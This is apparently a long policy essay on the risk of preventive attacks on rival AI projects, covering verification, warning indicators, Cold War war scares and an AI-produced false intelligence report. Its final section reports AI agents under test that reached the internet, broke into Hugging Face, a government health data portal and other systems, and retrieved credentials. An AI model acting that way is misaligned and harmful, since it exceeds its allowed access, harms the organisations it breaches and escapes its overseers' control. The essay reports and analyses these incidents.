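Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, explain why inspection works for some technologies and fails for others. Inspectors need to tell military uses from civilian ones without learning too much else. Nuclear technology largely meets both conditions because its sites are specialised, and an inspector at a power station learns almost nothing about the country's aircraft or tanks. AI meets neither, because the same model may plan deliveries or military operations and the technology is used throughout the economy. To check what a model is for, inspectors could need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

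During the Cold War, a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell the two apart by physical measurement, but no such measurement shows what an AI model will do, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would make military AI recognisable, for instance with digital watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to sell to governments or to avoid exclusion from large markets. This could make AI-equipped weapons easier to identify, but it would reveal little about how close a civilian laboratory was to superintelligence. They also state that the arrangement can work only if reaching AGI first brings no overwhelming advantage. Leaders who believed this condition held would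 have little reason to consider a preventive attack.

Brundage is more hopeful because he wants to inspect how chips are used, which is simpler. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors who knew where the advanced chips were could check whether their owners had accounted for all the chips' capacity. Special hardware might confirm how the chips had been used without revealing the model. Brundage thinks this is feasible for frontier systems, though not for the many smaller ones.

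Inspectors can confirm a declared training run by examining it, but ruling out a secret run is harder because they have to account for almost every chip in the country. If a country had five million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for a very large cluster. Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025) discuss this imbalance in *Verification for International AI Governance* and still think verification may be workable. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) similarly argue that states could ban some military uses of AI if the ban was clear and compliance could be checked. The American think tank NIPP objects to the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and arms control was built to count and limit weapons.

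The history of nuclear testing suggests that better instruments would not settle the argument over whether a rival's AI progress can be judged from outside. In early 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

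Daley applies this to a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them, but neither has to stop. The agreement would give each side early warning, since a large run needs chips, power and coordination before the model is finished. But the data used to prove compliance could also reveal how a laboratory works, which sites do secret government work, and how quickly the country could gather its chips for an emergency. Better AI would make it possible to learn more from the same data, including data collected years earlier.

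Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying makes a government restrict access, and the restrictions leave doubt about compliance. Opponents at home then use the doubt to demand stricter inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Daley's main suggestion for slowing this cycle is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that inspectors learn whether the inspected side is complying and as little else as possible, and so that the inspected side can check what they took. Nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined state.

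The agreement would also have gaps. A developer can improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer, and more efficient algorithms could bring a dangerous run below the declared threshold. If inspectors found a secret run only after the developer had copied the model, their government would learn of it too late for the warning to be useful. The leading state would probably refuse to join if it thought a large lead would bring lasting dominance. Daley's agreement is most plausible when neither side is sure that a lead would last.

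Political conditions are also poor. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that verified compliance has declined for thirty years. But technical work can begin before governments agree on anything. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. Daley thinks an AI equivalent would have to work in much shorter cycles, and that it could start with unofficial exercises in which laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists test what a monitoring system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

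## Signs that a government is preparing to act

Outsiders can watch for signs that a government fears a rival's AI project, even though they may never learn exactly how close the project is to success. Before it attacks, a government has to collect new information, consult people, ready its forces or hackers, and think about retaliation. Each step involves more people, and some leave traces that satellites or network defenders can find.

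The table lists the main indicators. Steps marked "past cases" were taken before an attack on a nuclear programme, or when a government was considering or threatening one. Steps marked "inferred" would probably be part of an attack on an AI project, though no such attack has yet tested this.

| Group | Indicator | Basis | Who would see it | How early | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
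| Language | Leaders call a rival's project intolerable and set a condition or deadline | Past cases | Anyone | Months or years | Strikes, or a bluff |
| Language | Officials treat the rival's lead as permanent and time as nearly gone | Inferred | Insiders, partly the public | Months or years | Any attack |
| Intelligence | Spy agencies get orders to find out when a project will finish and which sites it depends on | Past cases | Insiders, sometimes the target | A year or more | Any attack |
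| Groundwork | Envoys ask other states for help, permission or a promise to stay out | Past cases | Those states | Weeks to a year or more | Mostly strikes |
| Groundwork | Officials argue that a civilian data centre is a lawful target | Inferred | Anyone | Weeks or months | Strikes or open cyberattack |
| Planning | A leader asks for an option that is ready to use, and units rehearse it | Past cases | Insiders, foreign spies | Weeks to a year | Strikes or open cyberattack |
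| Networks | Intruders keep hidden access to AI developers or their power suppliers and steal nothing | Inferred | Victims, security companies | Years, or no warning | Sabotage or cyberattack |
| Networks | A project suffers suspicious failures, fires or deaths | Past cases | Victims, police | Years, or no warning | Sabotage already under way |
| Forces | Bombers, ships or missile units move into range, or routine flying stops | Past cases | Foreign intelligence, amateur trackers | Days to months | Strikes |
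| Protection | Diplomats' families and other staff leave | Past cases | Anyone | A few days at most | Strikes |
| Protection | A government orders its own developers to scatter chips, copy models or accept air defences | Inferred | Developers, suppliers, satellite analysts | Weeks to years | Fear of retaliation for an open attack |

### What leaders say and what they ask

Leaders' public statements are among the earliest signs and are easy to collect, but they can easily be insincere. Politicians call a rival's progress alarming to win votes, research money or tighter export controls. A threat deserves more attention when it names a condition, sets a date and comes from someone who can order an attack. Even then, the leader may hope the threat will make an attack unnecessary. A government that wants to damage a project secretly has good reason to say nothing.

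Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the nationalist Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote on the Phoenix news site in September 2026 that he would not rule out an American attack on Chinese data centres if Washington believed that other methods had failed to hold China back, that it could destroy the sites, and that China would not strike back. An American official who complains that chip controls have failed, or who dismisses Chinese threats as bluster, may be revealing one of these beliefs, or may simply want stricter chip controls.

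The questions leaders ask their intelligence services are better evidence than public statements, because leaders ask them in private and want true answers. A question is stronger evidence if the answer would be useful mainly to an attacker, such as how long the owner would need to repair a site. The CIA's question in 1963 about whether the suspected reactor at Baotou was running is an example. Questions about how good a rival's models are reveal less, because every government with an AI industry wants to know that. Trade officials also have their own reasons to ask where smuggled chips end up.

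A government may request intelligence on a rival's AI sites a year or more before an attack, but only people with access to those requests would know about them. The target might notice more spy flights or more attempts to recruit its employees, but ordinary espionage could also explain both. The requests would also reveal little about the method of attack, since saboteurs and bomber crews both need to know which sites matter.

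### Legal and diplomatic groundwork

Every government in the nuclear cases compared earlier sounded out another government beforehand. A government considering action against a rival's AI project might approach states that host its air bases, sell chipmaking equipment or have the rival's data centres on their soil. The state approached would see this sign directly, but the public would learn of it only through a leak. Allies regularly discuss AI, so a meeting on the subject is not a warning sign. A request to use an ally's airspace, or a question about how the ally would react if a Chinese data centre burned down, would be much harder to explain innocently.

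When a government sounds out its allies about acting against a rival's AI project, this mostly suggests that it is considering a military strike rather than a cyberattack. Aircraft may need foreign bases, refuelling and permission to cross a border, and an ally within range of retaliation will want to know about the strike in advance. A cyberattack can often go ahead without these arrangements.

A government that plans to use force openly also needs a legal case. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and training a language model is not an armed attack. Lawyers would have to argue that the project posed an imminent threat. During a war, they could instead argue that the data centre served the enemy's armed forces, much as Iran's Revolutionary Guards did after hitting Amazon's sites in the Gulf. If officials began to describe commercial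 data centres this way in peacetime, anyone could hear it weeks or months before an attack. But officials might also say this to justify sanctions or persuade a legislature to pay for defences.

### Plans and exercises

Armed forces plan for many wars that never happen, so a plan alone is a very weak sign. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan in 1963 for attacking China's nuclear sites, and no attack followed. A plan becomes more worrying as commanders assign particular units to it, work out how much notice they need, and rehearse, because these steps let a leader order the attack at short notice. Insiders would see nearly all of this, but foreign intelligence might detect only the rehearsals, such as the Soviet bombers' practice strikes in 1969.

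An exercise is a weak sign too, unless new orders, money or posts follow within a few months. An outsider who sees no exercise can't conclude much about whether a government is preparing a cyberattack, because a small team inside one agency could prepare one.

### Pre-positioning and Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case of pre-positioning involves Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, the American cyber defence agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that they had found the group mainly in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, on the American mainland and in territories including Guam. They judged with "high confidence" that it was preparing to disrupt services.

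The agencies gave several reasons for thinking this was more than spying. The choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. The hackers did little except study the networks and collect login details, and private investigators did not see them take any other data. They returned to the same organisations over several years to check that their access still worked, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

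None of the official explanations of Volt Typhoon involves AI. CISA expects China to use the group's access "in the event of a major crisis or conflict". In May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports the assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. Its oldest footholds date from early 2019 or before, when few governments worried about AGI.

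Analysts disagree about how much access Volt Typhoon still has. HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says* reports that American officials thought they had dealt with the group fairly well. But in October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, reported that since late 2023 the group had worked through chains of hijacked devices that it replaced every day. Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (2026) reports that the researchers had notified hundreds of victims. Michael Horka, who led the work, warned that even this was not a "complete census". Defenders can therefore believe they have stopped an intrusion campaign when they have only stopped detecting it.

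Recent reports repeatedly describe China-backed hacking of American energy targets. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the campaign had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. In August, American authorities had disrupted a China-backed operation whose targets over several years included the Energy Department and power companies, according to court records described in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). In December 2025, experts told Congress that China had penetrated networks that control the American grid and could use them to cut off electricity in a crisis (The Washington Times, 2025).

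Access to the electricity grid could be used against an AI project, because a large data centre without mains power can run only as long as its generators last. But cutting the power would also hit ports, hospitals and military bases, and China would want that ability for a war over Taiwan whether or not AGI existed. Hidden access to an AI developer's systems, or to a substation that mostly supplies one data centre, would be more specific evidence of a plan to stop an AI project. So would an intruder at a laboratory who did not copy the model weights. Someone who copies the weights probably wants to use them, which fits the strategy of following the leader better than a plan to stop it.

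The same access may also serve several purposes. CISA and its foreign partners warned in April 2026 that Volt Typhoon and similar groups used hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, describes Chinese hacking as a source of leverage in peacetime as well as a weapon in war. On that view, China benefits when the United States knows roughly what attacks China could carry out, even if China never carries them out.

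Hackers may need months or years to pre-position themselves in a rival's networks, so a defender who finds them early has a long time to respond. If nobody finds them, they can do damage within minutes of receiving an order.

### Forces, staff and AI sites

Military movements suggest that a government is preparing a strike, and larger attacks give more warning. According to Mazarr, each country has hundreds of AI-related targets. Attacking a large share of them would require a build-up that satellites could photograph days or weeks ahead. An attack on two or three data centres could use forces already in the region and might give only hours of warning.

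If the United States or China readied its forces against the other, the usual explanations would be an exercise, a show of force or a coming war over Taiwan. To invade Taiwan, China would have to gather landing ships, troops and medical supplies on its coast, none of which it would need to attack AI sites. If long-range bombers and missile units went on alert while no invasion force was gathering, a limited strike would become the likelier explanation, although the target could be something other than AI.

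Withdrawing diplomats' families is a late sign, as it was before the attack on Iran in June 2025. A government preparing for retaliation over AI might also call home its researchers and company executives. They are less visible than embassy staff, and a government might also recall them because it fears spying or arrests.

A government that planned to bomb a rival's data centres would also expect the rival to attack its own, a reason for precautions that had no close equivalent in the nuclear cases. Beforehand, it might tell developers to copy their models to distant sites, spread out their chips, install more generators or accept air defences nearby. Developers and their suppliers would know first, and satellites would later show some of the building work.

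These precautions are also what Frelinger and Mueller recommend to a country that only wants to survive an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that even rumours of hardened data centres could frighten a rival. Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have given all operators a reason to review their defences. A sudden government order would be a stronger sign than steady building by companies, especially if developers had to interrupt profitable work to obey it.

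### How much a sign is worth

An indicator has diagnostic value if it appears more often before an attack than when no attack is coming. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack on an AI project is 0.5% in any quarter, or about 2% a year. Suppose also that diplomats' families leave before 80% of attacks, but leave in 5% of quarters with no attack, because governments sometimes withdraw people for other reasons.

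In 10,000 such quarters there would be 50 attacks. Families would leave before 40 of them, and also in about 498 of the 9,950 quiet quarters. Of the 538 quarters in which families leave, 40 would therefore end in an attack, a chance of about 7%. That is about fifteen times the starting figure of 0.5%, but no attack would follow in about thirteen cases out of fourteen.

Now suppose that bombers move into range before 60% of attacks and in 6% of quiet quarters, which makes this sign ten times as likely before an attack. The effect of seeing both signs depends on whether they are independent. They are independent if, in quiet quarters, bombers are as likely to move whether or not families are leaving, and the same is true before attacks.

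| What the analyst sees | Quarters with an attack | Quiet quarters | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Families leave | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| Families leave and bombers move, independently | 24 | 30 | 45% |
| Families leave and bombers move, both because of one crisis | 28 | 349 | 7% |
| Families stay | 10 | 9,452 | 0.1% |

The fourth row instead covers a crisis over Taiwan in which families leave and bombers move whether or not anyone plans to attack an AI project. Once families have left, bombers move in 70% of cases whether or not an attack is coming, so the second sign adds no information. The overall figures of 60% and 6% still hold because bombers move less often when families stay. In practice, a second sign usually adds some information, but less than it would if the two signs were independent. If families have already left and bombers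 are three times as likely to move when an attack is coming, their movement raises the chance of an attack to about 19%. An analyst therefore has to ask what else could have caused all the signs before adding them up.

The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. A 0.5% chance is odds of about 0.005. Families are 16 times more likely to leave when an attack is coming than when it is not (80% divided by 5%), so their departure raises the odds to 0.080, a chance of about 7%. A second, independent sign that is ten times more likely before an attack raises the odds to 0.80, a chance of about 45%.

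The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If an attack has a 0.1% chance per quarter, the departure of families raises it only to 1.6%. If the starting chance is 2%, it rises to about 25%. Someone who agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that every bid for dominance already risks sabotage will start with a higher figure than someone persuaded by Burdette and Demelash that war is improbable. The two can agree completely about the sign and still disagree about whether it justifies alerting the president immediately.

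Volt Typhoon is a poor indicator by this measure. The hacking group has been active since at least mid-2021, more than twenty quarters, and no account of it describes a destructive attack. Because its activity is always present, it doesn't help identify which quarter is dangerous, so the estimate stays at 0.5%. A change in the group's behaviour, such as a shift from targeting water companies to targeting AI laboratories, might raise the estimate.

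### Why sabotage may come without a sign

Most of the indicators exist because an open attack needs a lot of help and invites retaliation. A saboteur who expects to stay hidden has much less need to consult allies, make a legal case, move aircraft or bring families home. The saboteur still has to gather information and gain access, but signs of either could also indicate ordinary spying.

Sabotage may be hard to recognise even afterwards. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that the results of training runs are unpredictable even without faults, so the developer may blame a disappointing model on bad luck. The developer's engineers would probably be the first to suspect sabotage, but the company might keep quiet to protect its reputation or because it had no proof. Foreign governments and the public would then not know there was a failure to investigate.

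Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sabotage has the same 0.5% chance per quarter, and that analysts would see a certain sign before only 10% of sabotage operations and in 5% of quarters without sabotage. Seeing the sign doubles the chance of sabotage to 1%, but not seeing it lowers the chance only to 0.47%. In the earlier example, the absence of a departure lowered the chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.1%. A quarter without warning signs is therefore fairly good evidence against a large air attack but almost no evidence against sabotage.

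### Washington and Beijing

American preparations would probably leak in more places. Congress has to approve money for new intelligence work, officials talk to reporters, and private companies own most of the data centres. An order to scatter chips would reach many employees, and perhaps shareholders. But people in Washington with no power to order an attack also produce a constant supply of alarming speeches, war games and proposals. A foreign analyst could easily find many apparent signs in a year when nobody in government was considering an attack. American decisions can also be sudden and therefore hard to foresee, as the bombing of Iran in June 2025 showed.

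The Chinese Communist Party controls the country's main newspapers and the ministries' public statements. A new official phrase about a foreign AI project would probably have approval from above, so it would mean more than the same phrase from an American senator, though outsiders would learn much less about the debate behind it. Chinese leaders have also sent warnings through other governments. In October 1950, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene in Korea if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials discounted the warning, partly because they distrusted the ambassador. A warning about AI might likewise reach a third country before it appeared in print.

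The United States and China would also probably use different methods. The United States has bases and bombers close to China and would probably have to consult Japan or other allies before using them. China would find it much harder to hit the American mainland without nuclear weapons, so it would more likely attack through computer networks or strike American data centres in other countries. There would therefore probably be more diplomatic and military signs before an American strike than before a Chinese operation against an American project.

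Public knowledge of intrusions is also one-sided, because most of the detailed accounts come from American agencies and companies describing Chinese hacks of American networks. Those accounts contain very little about American hacking in China.

### The public record in late 2026

Chinese pre-positioning is the clearest sign in the public record. It is serious evidence of preparation for a conflict over Taiwan, but only weak evidence of preventive action against American AI, because it is old and a Taiwan conflict explains it better. CISA's list of affected sectors does not include AI laboratories. However, the victims identified by Black Lotus Labs included IT firms and universities, so some of the access could reach organisations that do AI work.

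American intelligence agencies are also paying more attention to AI. Their March 2026 annual threat assessment treats it far more prominently than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and warns that other powers' progress is challenging American economic and security advantages. However, it mostly treats AI as something that changes every other threat, from Russia to terrorism. This is consistent with the agencies wanting to understand a technology already in use on battlefields, and it does not show that anyone has asked them to find targets.

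What American officials say about deadlines and permanent leads is a better guide than how often they mention super intelligence. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the term as a replacement for "Artificial Intelligence", so an official who uses it may now be talking about a program that sorts tax forms. A Chinese analyst who counted the term in speeches would see a sudden jump that October and might wrongly conclude that Washington expected a breakthrough.

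Chinese official language has been fairly mild. On September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that spreading stories about an AI threat served nobody's interests, and called for open and inclusive development, according to China.com. His statement answered a question about American companies that had called Chinese AI a threat, so it is not evidence of how Beijing would respond to a threat of force.

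Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly drawn a red line backed by a threat to attack the other's AI project. Hu wrote that officials in neither country discussed such a showdown in public, though he had every reason to quote an American threat if there had been one. He wanted China to treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and to respond by hitting American bases and data centres in Asia, as well as targets on the American mainland. But he was describing retaliation, and he wrote explicitly as a private citizen.

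Much of the public talk about bombing data centres goes back to Stokes's report for the think tank CNAS, which is a proposal and not government policy. The Chinese-language site chinesepress.com also said that such a report was not a decision by the American government, though it added that discussing military strikes so openly was poisonous in itself. When Stokes said in September that agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need, he implied that they had not yet started, though as an outsider he might not know.

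In early September the United States and China were also preparing to hold their first formal talks on AI safety in the middle of the month, according to a Reuters report cited by Yam News (2026). The agenda included cyberattacks that use AI, and Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on September 24. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) also expected Xi in Washington. A government that is still negotiating has something to lose by attacking, but the talks are only mildly reassuring because both attacks on Iran came during negotiations.

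People outside government cannot observe several of the most useful signs, such as whether the United States or China has quietly asked an ally about an attack, drawn up a list of AI sites, or ordered its hackers to break into a rival's laboratories. In the nuclear cases, some of the equivalent facts took decades to become public, so a lack of public evidence now does not mean that neither government has taken these steps.

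Military movements and the protection of AI sites are easier to see but hard to interpret. American and Chinese forces operate around Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and data centre owners are reacting to this year's drone attacks. It is unclear from public information whether either government has moved forces, withdrawn staff or fortified a site because of a rival's AI project. The public signs therefore give an analyst little reason to raise a low estimate of the danger much, or to lower a high one, especially a high estimate of the danger of sabotage.

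## How signs are misread and how that leads to escalation

Washington and Beijing can both see many of these signs, but neither can trust the other to explain them honestly. A government that wrongly expects an attack may disperse its AI chips, put forces on alert or break into its rival's networks to learn more. The rival then sees real preparations and has more reason to be afraid, which can help cause the attack that the first government wrongly expected.

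### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the best-known account of this process. When a state arms for its own safety, others arm in response, and everyone can end up with more weapons and less security. Jervis argued that how severe this dilemma is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A country that builds border forts when forts can stop an army is unlikely to alarm its neighbors. The danger is greatest when the attacker has the advantage and offensive and defensive preparations look the same, because a state that waits to be sure may lose its chance to act.

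Hardening a data centre looks defensive, but an observer who believes in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Secrecy is also ambiguous, because a laboratory that stops publishing makes its work harder to steal but also hides any breakthrough.

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis explained why governments often choose the wrong response to a hostile rival. Threats will make a rival that is hostile out of fear more hostile, and reassurance may help, but a rival that is hostile out of ambition may take reassurance for weakness. Governments often can't tell which kind they face, and they tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. An American official who knows that the new walls are there to stop drones may dismiss a Chinese protest about them as a pretext.

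### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, applied Jervis's argument to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). He considers break-ins meant to defend the intruder's own networks, as well as those meant for espionage or sabotage. For example, he describes how the US National Security Agency entered computers used by Chinese military hackers, partly to protect American networks from them. If the Chinese had found the intruders, they could not have told from the intrusion alone that its purpose was defensive.

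The intruder's purpose can also change after the victim has worked it out. Someone who broke in to read files may be able to use the same access to delete them a year later. It is harder for a state to prove that it has given up all its hidden access to a network than to show that it has pulled its tanks back from a border.

A government that spies on a rival's AI project to avoid a false alarm can end up alarming the rival. Suppose China fears that an American laboratory has fully automated its research. Breaking into the laboratory may be the surest way to find out, and a good look inside might calm Beijing. But if the laboratory finds the intruders, Washington will see a rival that has access to an AI project and no innocent way to explain it.

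States have broken into each other's networks for decades with less escalation than theory suggests. The victims have almost always responded with indictments, sanctions or hacking of their own. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in a 2019 survey experiment that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. But none of the past intrusions threatened something the victim thought would permanently decide the balance of power, so they may be a poor guide to how a government would react if it believed AGI was months away.

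### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war, and that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence would jointly search for signs of a surprise attack. They called the operation RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941, which had caught Stalin unprepared. They also knew that NATO planned to put American Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, and that these missiles had a flight time of about ten minutes or less.

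Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, supplied much of what historians know about the search. He and Christopher Andrew published the instructions in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991). In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent London a list of twenty indicators. Officers were to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, follow the movements of senior officials, and find out whether church leaders and bankers had received any warning. Headquarters thought a rise in the price paid to blood donors might be an important sign, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid.

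Each item has some logic, since a government about to start a nuclear war would probably work late and stock up on blood. But ministries also work late before a budget, and the Centre had little idea how often its signs appeared when no attack was coming. It also wanted a report every two weeks. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues in London did not expect an attack, but reported alarming details because the Centre had asked for them. The reports alarmed the Centre, which then asked for more.

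A calculation with invented numbers shows how much harm this can do. Suppose each of twenty signs appears in 10% of ordinary fortnights and 15% of fortnights before an attack, independently of the others. An officer should then expect to see about two signs in an ordinary fortnight. Those two multiply the odds of an attack by 2.25, but the absence of the other eighteen multiplies them by about 0.36, so the estimate should fall by about a fifth. If the officer reports only the two signs, the Centre will instead more than double its estimate, and six such reports in a row would raise it from 0.5% to about 39%.

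The KGB also tried to measure the danger with a computer model. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, the model combined about 40,000 weighted factors into a single score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet experts thought their country would be safe at 60, and in 1984 the model put it at 45. A Politburo member could not have told from that number how much of it was guesswork. Today's rankings of national AI strength, which add up many weighted factors, could mislead a frightened reader in the same way.

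### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly rehearsal of its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on September 1, killing 269 people, and the first Pershing II missiles were due within weeks. The exercise used a new format for nuclear messages and took commanders through the stages of alert up to a simulated nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that during the exercise KGB headquarters sent its European offices an urgent telegram that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. It suggested the alert might be a response to the recent bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, or the start of a countdown to a first strike.

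The Soviet air force stopped routine flights and put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed some unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. If the US had raised it, Soviet officers would have seen a real American alert in the middle of an exercise they already distrusted.

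How close the danger came is still in dispute. In its 1990 review, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board criticised American analysts who in 1984 had treated Soviet alarm mainly as propaganda. It also thought Perroots had been lucky, because he made the right choice without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

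The historian Simon Miles rejects this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries. He found no evidence that Soviet-bloc leaders expected an attack that week. Their intelligence services had followed the exercise in earlier years and knew what it was. The KGB was also still building RYAN in November 1983.

The board relied heavily on intelligence about aircraft and alerts, whereas Miles looked at what intelligence services and leaders wrote. Both could be partly right, since air commanders may have taken precautions that the Politburo never thought necessary. A memo by Perroots, which the State Department published in 2021, supports the board's account of the alert. According to the memo, the Soviet air force chief ordered units in Poland to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The memo does not establish that the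 leaders in Moscow feared an attack, and many of the Soviet files that might settle the question are closed.

If Miles is right, the Soviet services stayed calm largely because they had seen the same exercise before. Governments have no such experience with AI projects. The first time Washington moves its best models to protected sites, or rehearses an emergency in which China reaches AGI, Chinese analysts will have no earlier example to compare it with.

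### A false report about a Chinese ship

A more recent misreading came from an AI system. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 18, 2026), Lillis and Cohen describe an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

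Schuler (2026) describes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

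The account comes from four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story published by The Straits Times. One of them said that the intelligence report "almost started a war", but a boarding would not necessarily have led to one. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapon ingredients to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks before inspectors found nothing. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. The 1993 error was made without AI, but in 2026 AI made it easier for one analyst to produce a finished report that appeared to draw on several kinds of intelligence.

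Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot was working under direct human supervision when it nearly misled the military. People caught the mistake by going back to the evidence about the cargo.

A similar error about an AI project would be harder to catch, because officials could not board anything to check. An analyst might ask a chatbot whether power use, chip imports and job advertisements in a Chinese province point to a secret training run, and get a confident yes. If analysts at three agencies put the same question to the same model, they might get three matching answers and mistake them for independent confirmation. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for checking the systems' output.

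### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and the company did not know whose model was behind it. The following week OpenAI admitted that the intruders were models it had been testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the models found a way onto the internet during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to complete the test.

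Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, as it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that the intrusions had gone undetected earlier in the year.

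A government was also a victim. Early on June 19, an experimental OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

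OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the intrusion nine days after the email was sent and three months after the break-in, even though Australia is an American ally and nobody was trying to hide the facts from it in a crisis.

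The first notice was also wrong on an important point. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. By September 29, it said the model had retrieved credentials as well as internal files, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A victim would expect an intruder to collect credentials before a later attack.

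OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes intrusion by an AI agent as a new kind of cyber incident. The victim sees commands, copied files and stolen passwords, but not the agent's original instructions. Tens of thousands of actions in a weekend might look like the work of a large, well-funded team. An agent may also pick targets that make no sense for its apparent owner, as when OpenAI's models broke into another American AI company, and a suspicious analyst may infer a hidden strategic purpose.

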